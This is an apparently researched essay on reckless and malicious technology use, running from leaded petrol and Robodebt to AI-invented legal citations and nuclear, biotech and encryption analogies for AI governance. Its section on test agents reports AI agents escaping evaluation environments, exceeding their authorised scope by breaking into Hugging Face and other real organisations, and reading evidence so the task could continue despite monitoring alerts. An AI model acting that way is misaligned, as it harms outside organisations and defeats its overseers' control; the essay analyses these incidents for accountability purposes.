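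In October 1924, workers making the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began hallucinating and having convulsions. Five died and dozens went to hospital, as Arab News' *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* recounts. Staff had already nicknamed the place the "looney gas building". Thomas Midgley, the engineer who had discovered the additive's effect, had taken several weeks off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. Yet a few days after the workers fell ill, he washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters and breathed its vapour to persuade them that it was safe.

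The makers of the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated. The committee examined about 250 men over a few months and found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and asked for further studies with public funding. Congress did not fund them, and for the next four decades the lead and car industries paid for most of the research. Robert Kehoe, a doctor who also worked for the additive's manufacturer, did much of it and argued that the additive should stay on sale until someone proved that it harmed the public.

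In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, correctly predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural, and in 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman found lower intelligence scores in children with more lead in their teeth. The industry disputed both men's work. The United States began to cut lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars, and the average American's blood lead fell by more than three quarters in little over a decade.

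Poorer countries took much longer. Algeria was the last to stop using leaded petrol, in July 2021, almost 97 years after the refinery deaths. Less than 20 years earlier, 117 countries still used it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide*.

UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45 trillion a year. The savings estimate is less certain. Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* traces it to a 2010 study from a Californian university that counted lower crime among the main benefits, and researchers still disagree about how much lead contributes to crime. But even a fraction of these totals would make leaded petrol one of the most harmful products ever sold.

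Early warnings are not always right. Decades of research have not confirmed the fear that mobile phones cause brain cancer, for example. The makers of leaded petrol were reckless because they kept selling it without the independent studies that could have settled the matter, even though workers had already died and the danger to the public was plausible. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, which is a much lower standard than the proof of harm Kehoe demanded. Under his standard, the public bore the risk for as long as the harm remained uncertain.

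### Robodebt

Software made a similar shift in the burden of proof possible in Australia. From 2015 to 2019 the government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. The software was far simpler than AI. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to get a fortnightly average, then compared that average with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. She correctly reported no income in those 13 fortnights. The software assumed that she had earned A$1,000 in each of them, so she appeared to have cheated. She then had to either pay or find old payslips to show that she owed nothing.

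Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year themselves. After automating the checks, the government was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week. In 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving demands for payment.

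The commission also found that officials had plenty of warning. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled that debts calculated like this had no legal basis. An appeal would have brought his ruling to public attention. The department didn't appeal, and it kept using the method for more than two years.

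Robodebt is hard to place in one category because a government did it to people under its power. The aim was to save money rather than to control or silence anyone, so recklessness describes its beginnings well. It came closer to oppressive use when officials kept sending the demands after they had good reason to think they were unlawful.

The Dutch tax authority did use machine learning, to pick out childcare benefit claims for extra checks. Its model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and the officials who reviewed the claims could not see why the model had chosen them. Officials, not the model, set the penalties, and they often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake. This ruined thousands of families, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. More advanced software would not have prevented either scandal while officials were willing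 to punish people based on an unexplained mismatch or score.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have less excuse than benefits clerks for trusting a computer, since checking sources is part of their job. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case reported around the world, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. In a 2025 blog post about the database, also titled *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he had "naively" expected the publicity in 2023 to stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712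 decisions by the end of 2025, about 90 percent of them written that year. Charlotin's database listed 1,398 by early May 2026. The software vendor Vaquill put the total at 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 American decisions.

The database therefore grew by about five cases a day in both parts of 2026, compared with fewer than two a day in 2025. Some of that growth may come from judges looking harder and Charlotin finding older decisions. The total is also tiny compared with the number of court filings, though it excludes invented cases that nobody noticed.

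Many of the people in the database represented themselves. A tenant without a lawyer may not know that a chatbot can invent a court decision, which makes him negligent at most. By 2026 a lawyer can hardly claim not to know this. Lawyers who pay for a specialist product still need to check its answers, since UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which legal search tools gave false answers 17 to 33 percent of the time.

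The penalties help explain why lawyers keep taking the risk. Many of the fines in the database are between $1,000 and $2,500, and other offenders get only a warning. If checking a brief takes three hours that a lawyer could bill at $300 each, skipping the check saves $900. With a fine of $2,500, skipping it saves money on average unless the court has more than a 36 percent chance of catching a mistake. This calculation leaves out the damage to the lawyer's reputation and to the client, who may lose the case.

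Judges and arbitrators have made the same mistake, with worse results for the people whose cases they decide. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months because the prosecutor had cited invented and misdescribed cases. It also sent the defendant's case back to the trial court.

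Acting on unchecked output can also put innocent people in jail. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his old driving licence photograph to a blurred security video. Officers treated the match as an identification rather than a lead, and held him for about 30 hours.

### Test agents that attacked real organisations

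In all these cases a person acted on a wrong answer. The break-ins of 2026 are harder to judge because the AI systems acted themselves. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told them to hack, but had not told them to hack Hugging Face. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the breach was serious but did limited immediate harm.

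Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had broken into three other organisations during exercises. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had wrongly believed that the exercises were cut off from the internet. In the worst of the three incidents, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

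Some critics consider these break-ins a human failure. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, use OpenAI's own disclosures to list the warnings that it had:

- On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it was not supposed to, but did not shut it down.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents, and staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
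- On 5 July another alert revealed that agents had taken control of one of OpenAI's internal systems. The company made partial repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- Between 10 and 13 July about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its models were responsible, but found the last one still running on 29 July.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives months earlier that nobody was monitoring the models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees are unnamed, but the reporters saw messages that support their account.

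In The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, compared the incident to a chemical spill. If a company's product ate through its container, he said, nobody would marvel at the chemistry. Nguyen and colleagues go further, arguing that a model's output is simply the result of human decisions. That is true of every machine, though, and taken literally it would mean that nothing ever malfunctions. An engineer still needs to know whether a brake failed because someone forgot to service it or because its design was faulty.

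The other reading is that the systems malfunctioned. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This reading suits OpenAI because it shifts attention from managers to models. Anthropic's change of mind is stronger evidence for it, because the company's first explanation had reflected better on its product.

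In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude apparently mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Anthropic also said that nobody had properly checked whether the test machines could reach the internet, watched the tests as they ran, or read the records carefully enough afterwards.

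After a longer investigation, Anthropic decided that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. The researchers re-ran the most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 real systems then ran. They restarted the model from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

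Anthropic now names "recklessness" as one of the models' two main faults, along with a tendency to read evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. The word fits the models' behaviour, but in law recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and nobody can yet say with confidence what a model is aware of. These findings are still Anthropic's account of its own product. The outside evaluator METR is also investigating and can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

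Both readings can be true, because misuse and malfunction can occur together, as they did in the 2018 Uber crash. Nobody asked the models to attack these organisations, but people chose to run hacking tests without the usual safeguards and were responsible for containing them.

How much blame those people deserve depends on what they knew. Anthropic's staff did not know that their tests were connected to the internet. They should have checked, so on the company's own account they were negligent rather than reckless in the legal sense. OpenAI's staff had seen agents break rules repeatedly before they restarted the tests on 7 July, and there is a strong case that restarting them was reckless. In their defence, the agents' misbehaviour inside the company did not establish that they would attack someone outside it, and testing a model for dangerous abilities before release is a good reason to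 take some risk. But taking a serious risk is justified only if there is no safer option, and OpenAI could have paused the tests.

Developers will have less excuse for another incident like the one involving Mythos 5. In Anthropic's simulation of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models still behaved similarly about 30 percent of the time.

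## Which earlier technologies AI resembles

Leaded petrol, dynamite and radio each help explain one kind of misuse. But people who write rules for AI usually want to compare it as a whole with a single earlier technology, because the comparison suggests a remedy. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, was a precedent for regulating AI. Someone who compares AI with electricity is more likely to ask for product standards than for inspectors.

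### What an analogy can do

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that researchers use the comparison for several purposes that do not require the two technologies to be much alike, although critics of such work usually object that they are too different.

One purpose of comparing AI with earlier technologies is to borrow concepts, such as deterrence. A group of researchers combined a model of a nuclear arms race with a model of companies racing for a patent, and found that spending more on safety could increase the danger because it encouraged developers to deploy immature systems sooner. This result may be useful even to people who think AI is nothing like nuclear weapons.

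Researchers also use nuclear history to identify policies that are likely to fail and to widen the range of options people will discuss. In 1946 the American government proposed giving an international body control of dangerous atomic work, including America's own. That precedent makes an international authority for AI chips sound less outlandish.

An analogy cannot show that a policy will work. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) caution in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that nuclear history happened only once and that a single large shock could have changed its course. They therefore focus more on how officials made decisions than on the outcomes. People also tend to pick the analogy that suits the remedy they already want, so it is safer to compare several technologies on the same criteria.

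| | Nuclear technology | Biotechnology | Cryptography | Electricity | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Few, mainly dangerous pathogens | None | None | Advanced chips for training, far fewer for running a finished model |
| Visible facilities | Usually, though small enrichment plants can be hidden | Rarely, since a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory | No | Power stations, but not most uses | Large data centres, but not small ones |
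| Separable civilian and military uses | Partly | Hardly | No | No | Rarely |
| Cost of copying | Very high | Low for anyone with a sample and the skill to grow it | Almost nothing | High, since each user needs a supply | Almost nothing for a trained model |
| Who develops it | Governments at first | Universities and companies | Governments until the 1970s, then academics and companies | Mostly companies | Mostly companies |
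| Agreement on the danger | Broad | Broad on weapons, weaker on research | Little | Broad on shocks and fires | Little |

No other technology in the table matches AI on every point. Several of the entries for AI have two parts because training a model is very different from using a finished one. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He found no perfect match, and concluded that the best precedent depends on how dangerous a kind of AI is, how much it costs to build and whether it needs anything physical that governments can control.

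### The atomic bomb and the limits of secrecy

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction five years earlier, realised that fission might produce one. He set out to persuade other physicists to keep quiet about this, but a bad cold delayed him (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had the same idea within about a week of one another. Szilard persuaded Fermi to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results in March and April 1939. By the end of April the German war office had a secret nuclear project.

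The American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, later kept its work secret on a much larger scale, but the secrecy revealed information. Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of prominent researchers disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the US government published an official account of the project that was supposed to leave out the most sensitive details. A sentence in the first edition mentioned a technical problem with reactors, and the second edition omitted it. The Soviets compared the two editions line by line and learned from the omission that the problem was important.

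Soviet spies obtained perhaps 10,000 pages of documents, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Ord cites estimates that this saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building its own bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the Soviets could have built one within a few years without any spying. Ord expects that even an AI company with wartime security would lose its key ideas to rivals within about two months to two years.

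Spies could copy research on the atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build the factories to make one, so it did not test a bomb until August 1949. The Manhattan Project cost about $1.8 billion in its three main years and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Scientific research accounted for about 8 percent of the money, and separating the right kind of uranium accounted for about 60 percent.

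Training a frontier AI model requires a huge investment in chips and electricity, but the finished product is a file that someone can steal. The thief can use it as soon as they have enough chips to run it, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it.

### The Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, many American officials and scientists thought only an international authority could prevent a nuclear arms race. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as one of its advisers, proposed that the United Nations own every uranium mine and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The committee did not think inspecting national programmes would be enough. It wanted to spread the authority's plants among many countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the arrangement broke down.

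The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN that June, calling it "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). But he had made the plan much harder for the Soviet Union to accept. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and the Soviet Union could not veto it in the Security Council. The Soviets would also have to reveal their uranium resources at the start, while the Americans kept their bombs until later.

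The Soviet Union made the opposite proposal, that every country destroy its atomic weapons within three months and punish its own violators. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet support.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the American plan for international control of atomic energy would probably have failed even without Baruch's changes, because the United States and the Soviet Union already distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946 both were negotiating mostly for propaganda. Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode also notes that the original proposal depended on American and Soviet cooperation. For AI, the clearest warning is that a leading country will struggle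 to persuade its rivals to accept a plan that lets it keep its lead until the end.

### Inspections and the spread of the bomb

A far less ambitious agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, did work. It opened for signature in 1968. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons but promised to negotiate on disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material, and they got access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further.

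IAEA inspectors work rather like auditors. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium each site holds. The inspectors weigh and sample it, seal containers and install cameras. They then calculate how much is missing:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg, ships 850 kg and has 342 kg left. The missing amount is 8 kg, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. But a 1 percent error in weighing the deliveries would come to 9 kg, so the apparent loss might only be a measurement error. Seals and cameras help inspectors find out whether any plutonium was actually removed.

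These checks cannot account for material that inspectors do not know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA adopted rules that let inspectors look more widely for undeclared work, but only in countries that agree to them.

India showed that a country could also get a bomb with openly supplied civilian help. Canada had given India a research reactor, and the United States had supplied heavy water to run it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, on 18 May 1974. India had never joined the treaty, and it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter conditions for sales.

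Even so, the bomb has spread much less than people once expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have it by the 1970s. Only ten have ever built nuclear weapons, according to Vermeer, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries relied on American or Soviet protection, and the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to give up their weapons programmes. But inspections made it easier for countries to give up the bomb without trusting their neighbours.

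### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make one of the fullest cases for the nuclear analogy. They find comparisons with electricity or the printing press useful but inadequate, because these convey too little of the danger to national security. They compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, since all of these can both strengthen a country and cause mass destruction.

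Some argue that advanced AI chips are strategically important in the way that uranium was in the nuclear era. A developer needs large numbers of them to train a frontier model, and very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that chips, like nuclear material, are expensive and countable. Inspectors could in principle apply the IAEA's material-accounting equation to a data centre, because removing a chip would leave a shortfall in the count.

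Hendrycks and colleagues propose three measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling. Companies would protect the weights of their strongest models from theft. They would also build safeguards against malicious users, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues also draw on the nuclear age in their plan for rivalry between great powers. Under mutual assured destruction, a government refrains from a nuclear attack because the victim would retaliate. They think something similar, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", already applies to AI. A government that tried to gain dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded, by hacking it or even bombing its data centres.

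This form of deterrence would be less reliable than the nuclear kind. Each government would have to know how close its rivals were to dominance, and a training run gives no signal as clear as a nuclear explosion. A government might also hesitate to attack. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

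For human misuse, the three measures against terrorists matter more than deterrence. But they would do little to stop the governments in charge of them from oppressing people. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left nuclear weapons with five governments, and a similar arrangement for chips would leave the most capable AI with the countries that controlled the supply, whose governments could still use it against their own citizens.

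### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that AI has no input like enriched uranium or plutonium that a group of suppliers can withhold. Smugglers have already taken many advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own. Better software can also reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

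Horowitz and Kahn somewhat exaggerate the contrast. Ord notes that uranium is common in low-grade ore, so nobody could have kept it from other countries forever. The hard part was enriching it or making plutonium, but enrichment became easier too. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union developed centrifuges that were about 50 times as efficient as the wartime methods, mostly by using existing engineering. Governments have therefore had to control a technology that became cheaper and easier to hide.

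But a bomb still needs several kilograms of fissile material, whereas the computing power needed for a particular AI capability can keep falling. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10,000 chips today, and that better methods halve the requirement every year. After *t* years it would take

10,000 / 2ᵗ chips

That is about 310 after five years and about 10 after ten. Chip controls could delay the spread of the ability for several years but not prevent it permanently. They would remain more useful against the newest models, which would still need a great many chips.

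Copying is an even larger difference. The IAEA's equation works because the same plutonium cannot be in two places at once. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original where it was, so nothing is missing. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, pointed out that people can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards by training it on a little more data. They also noted that many models only one generation behind the best were free to download.

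AI also has no clear division between civilian and military work. Klyman and Piliero say nuclear technology has one, because a country can run power reactors without making bomb-grade material. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disagrees. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she argues that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where to draw that line. The physics partly supports her, since enriching uranium for a power station takes more than half of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. But inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and they have no similar way to measure how close a language model is to a harmful use.

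AI differs from nuclear weapons in who builds it and how it gives a country power. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. Companies earn money by giving more people access, which governments never tried to do with the bomb. Horowitz and Kahn argue that even one old nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas AI becomes useful gradually as it improves. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra bombs add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Governments therefore have less reason to accept a limit on AI than on nuclear weapons.

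Röhrlich thinks some critics oversimplify the nuclear story when they say that AI cannot have a similar treaty because it has had no Hiroshima. Several early leaders doubted that they could stop the bomb from spreading at all. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 11 years after that. A disaster may make people more willing to consider controls, but they still have to decide what the controls should be.

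The nuclear analogy fits the training of frontier models fairly well, because training requires many scarce chips in large buildings. It fits finished models poorly, especially once people can download them.

### Biotechnology

Biologists have tried both voluntary restraint and a treaty. In the early 1970s they learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments until they understood the risks better, and laboratories around the world paused them.

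In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. Most were scientists, including five from the Soviet Union, but lawyers, officials and journalists also came. They agreed to resume most of the research, with precautions matched to the danger. Researchers doing riskier work, for example, would use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. American funding rules soon incorporated this approach, so researchers who depended on public grants had a strong reason to comply.

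Vermeer calls the Asilomar conference a success and attributes it partly to the small number of researchers and their fairly narrow safety question. Later disputes in genetics were harder. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited the genes of embryos that became babies. He had ignored Chinese regulations and international warnings, and other researchers who knew about the work had not stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

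AI researchers lack the consensus that made the 1974 pause possible. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked developers in an open letter to pause the training of the most powerful models. Vermeer notes that even many of its signatories ignored it. AI companies also depend on investors and customers more than on public grants, so a government cannot control them just by changing its funding rules.

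The organisers of the Asilomar conference deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. The Biological Weapons Convention already covered them. That treaty, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect a month after the conference, forbids countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. Unlike the later Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no inspection agency.

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the biological weapons treaty and then secretly broke it. It founded Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, in the early 1970s, and its weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a senior scientist who defected in 1989, and the Russian president,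 Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

Inspections might have made this programme riskier to run, but they would have been less effective than nuclear inspections. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Weighing stocks would not help much either, because microbes multiply. If bacteria divide every half hour, one becomes about a million in ten hours (2²⁰). Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk.

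Vermeer classes the genetic engineering of 1975 as not dual-use, although he acknowledges that biotechnology and its threats have changed since then. That classification makes the Asilomar conference look more reassuring than it should. The conference dealt with scientists who wanted to avoid accidents, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that such an agreement does little to stop a government that wants weapons. Asilomar is therefore a better model for preventing reckless use of AI than malicious use.

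Trained AI models resemble microbes in that a single copy is enough to make many more. But a biological attack also takes materials and laboratory work, which companies and officials can watch for, so the biotechnology analogy best fits particular uses of AI, especially those that require laboratory work. Klyman and Piliero propose requiring AI companies to assess the risks of advanced systems before releasing them, as laboratories do before dangerous research on pathogens.

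### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious work on encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Then academics invented methods suited to computer networks, and businesses began to need them. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, worried that it would become unable to read what it collected. It tried and failed to stop public funding for the research. It had more success after 1979, when it began discussing its concerns with universities and they agreed to a limited review of research before publication.

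That cooperation broke down as encryption became more important to business. The American government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. For much of the 1990s, companies could generally export software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits (ones and zeros). There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, few enough for a group of computers to try them all. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days, mostly with computers that were otherwise idle. The 128-bit keys that Americans could use at home would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long to break.

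The American government could not stop people from sharing encryption methods. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's code as a book. The export rules did not cover books, so a reader in another country could scan the pages and run the program. Some American judges concluded that the Constitution protects computer code as speech. The government removed most of the export restrictions in 2000.

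Vermeer thinks the controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, because ordinary customers used whatever came with their software. But the controls did not stop people who badly wanted it, who were the people the NSA worried about most. American companies also lost customers to foreign competitors. The weak encryption made for export remained in widely used software for years, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using it.

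The public benefited when the controls on strong encryption failed. Encryption now protects online payments, medical records and private messages, including those between dissidents whom governments want to watch. It also helps criminals hide from the police, and ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files. Most governments now accept these harms, although many still ask technology companies for a way to read encrypted messages.

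Supporters of open-weight models sometimes cite the history of encryption controls as a reason not to restrict these models. They are right that a government cannot easily recall published code, and that controls tend to stop casual users more than determined ones. But the analogy does not show that releasing a dangerous model would also turn out well. Encryption mainly protects its user, whereas an AI model can also help its user attack someone else. One skilled programmer can write an encryption program, but training a frontier model takes a large organisation, so a government has a realistic chance to act before the model is released.

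The cryptography analogy fits trained models that anyone can download, but it fits the training of frontier models badly and is little help in understanding models that people can use only through a company's service.

### Electricity and other general-purpose technologies

Economists use the term "general-purpose technology" for an invention that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and leads to many other inventions. Electricity is a standard example. Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that AI is a general-purpose technology but also shares some of the extreme risks of nuclear technology.

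The effects of such a technology can take a long time to appear. When American factories first bought electric motors, many simply replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The biggest gains came decades later, after engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Misuse of AI may develop similarly. The Chinese religious affairs unit has already reorganised its work around an AI assistant, but some other users still give Claude only small clerical tasks. Early cases may therefore understate what governments and criminals will do once they adapt.

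No country tries to keep electricity away from likely criminals. Governments set safety standards for wiring and appliances, and otherwise mostly regulate what people do with electricity. Since 2006, for example, European Union law has banned trade in electric chairs and in belts that give prisoners electric shocks, without needing to restrict power stations.

Horowitz and Kahn want to govern AI in much the same way, through bodies that already regulate medicines, aviation and telecommunications. Klyman and Piliero would likewise put more effort into limiting harmful behaviour than into controlling who has the technology. They cite a 1972 agreement that limited dangerous manoeuvres between American and Soviet ships but not the ships themselves, and a 2015 promise by the American and Chinese presidents not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. The second example is weaker because American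 officials later accused China of breaking the promise.

This approach works well for harms such as fraud, which the law already forbids, but less well for attacks so deadly that even one would be unacceptable. Unlike electricity, a capable model can also give expert advice.

The internet resembles AI more closely, since it also carries information and copies it easily. The American government paid for much of the early research, then left private organisations to develop the technical standards. Vermeer regards this as close to the best possible outcome for a technology that did not seem dangerous, and would use a similar model for kinds of AI that pose little risk.

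Vermeer uses the internet to illustrate the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but people do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become difficult and expensive. Vermeer suggests, for instance, that a different design for the system that turns website names into numerical addresses might have made it harder for authoritarian governments to censor the internet.

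The view of AI as a general-purpose technology fits its everyday uses, which make up most of what people do with it. It is least helpful for deciding whether to train or release a model with a dangerous new ability. Regulators can change the rules for a use after seeing harm, but a developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

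## Measures against malicious and reckless users

Governments and companies have many chances to prevent misuse before a model is available to download, and a few afterwards. Training a frontier model requires chips, and the developer then has to guard the weights, test the model and decide who may use it. A malicious user needs an account, useful answers and, for a biological attack, materials. The police may still catch a user whom nobody stopped earlier.

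### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls have had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), the analyst Gregory Allen says China finds these chips hard to reproduce. Export restrictions also limit the country's access to the machines that make them.

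Allen adds that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips have reached China anyway, including some at military research organisations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company never knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them. But The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that he conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some had ended up in China.

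The American government has also loosened the controls itself. In December 2025 it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, one of Nvidia's stronger chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad until the department issued an interim rule on this in November. A week later it blacklisted seven South-East Asian companies, including Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

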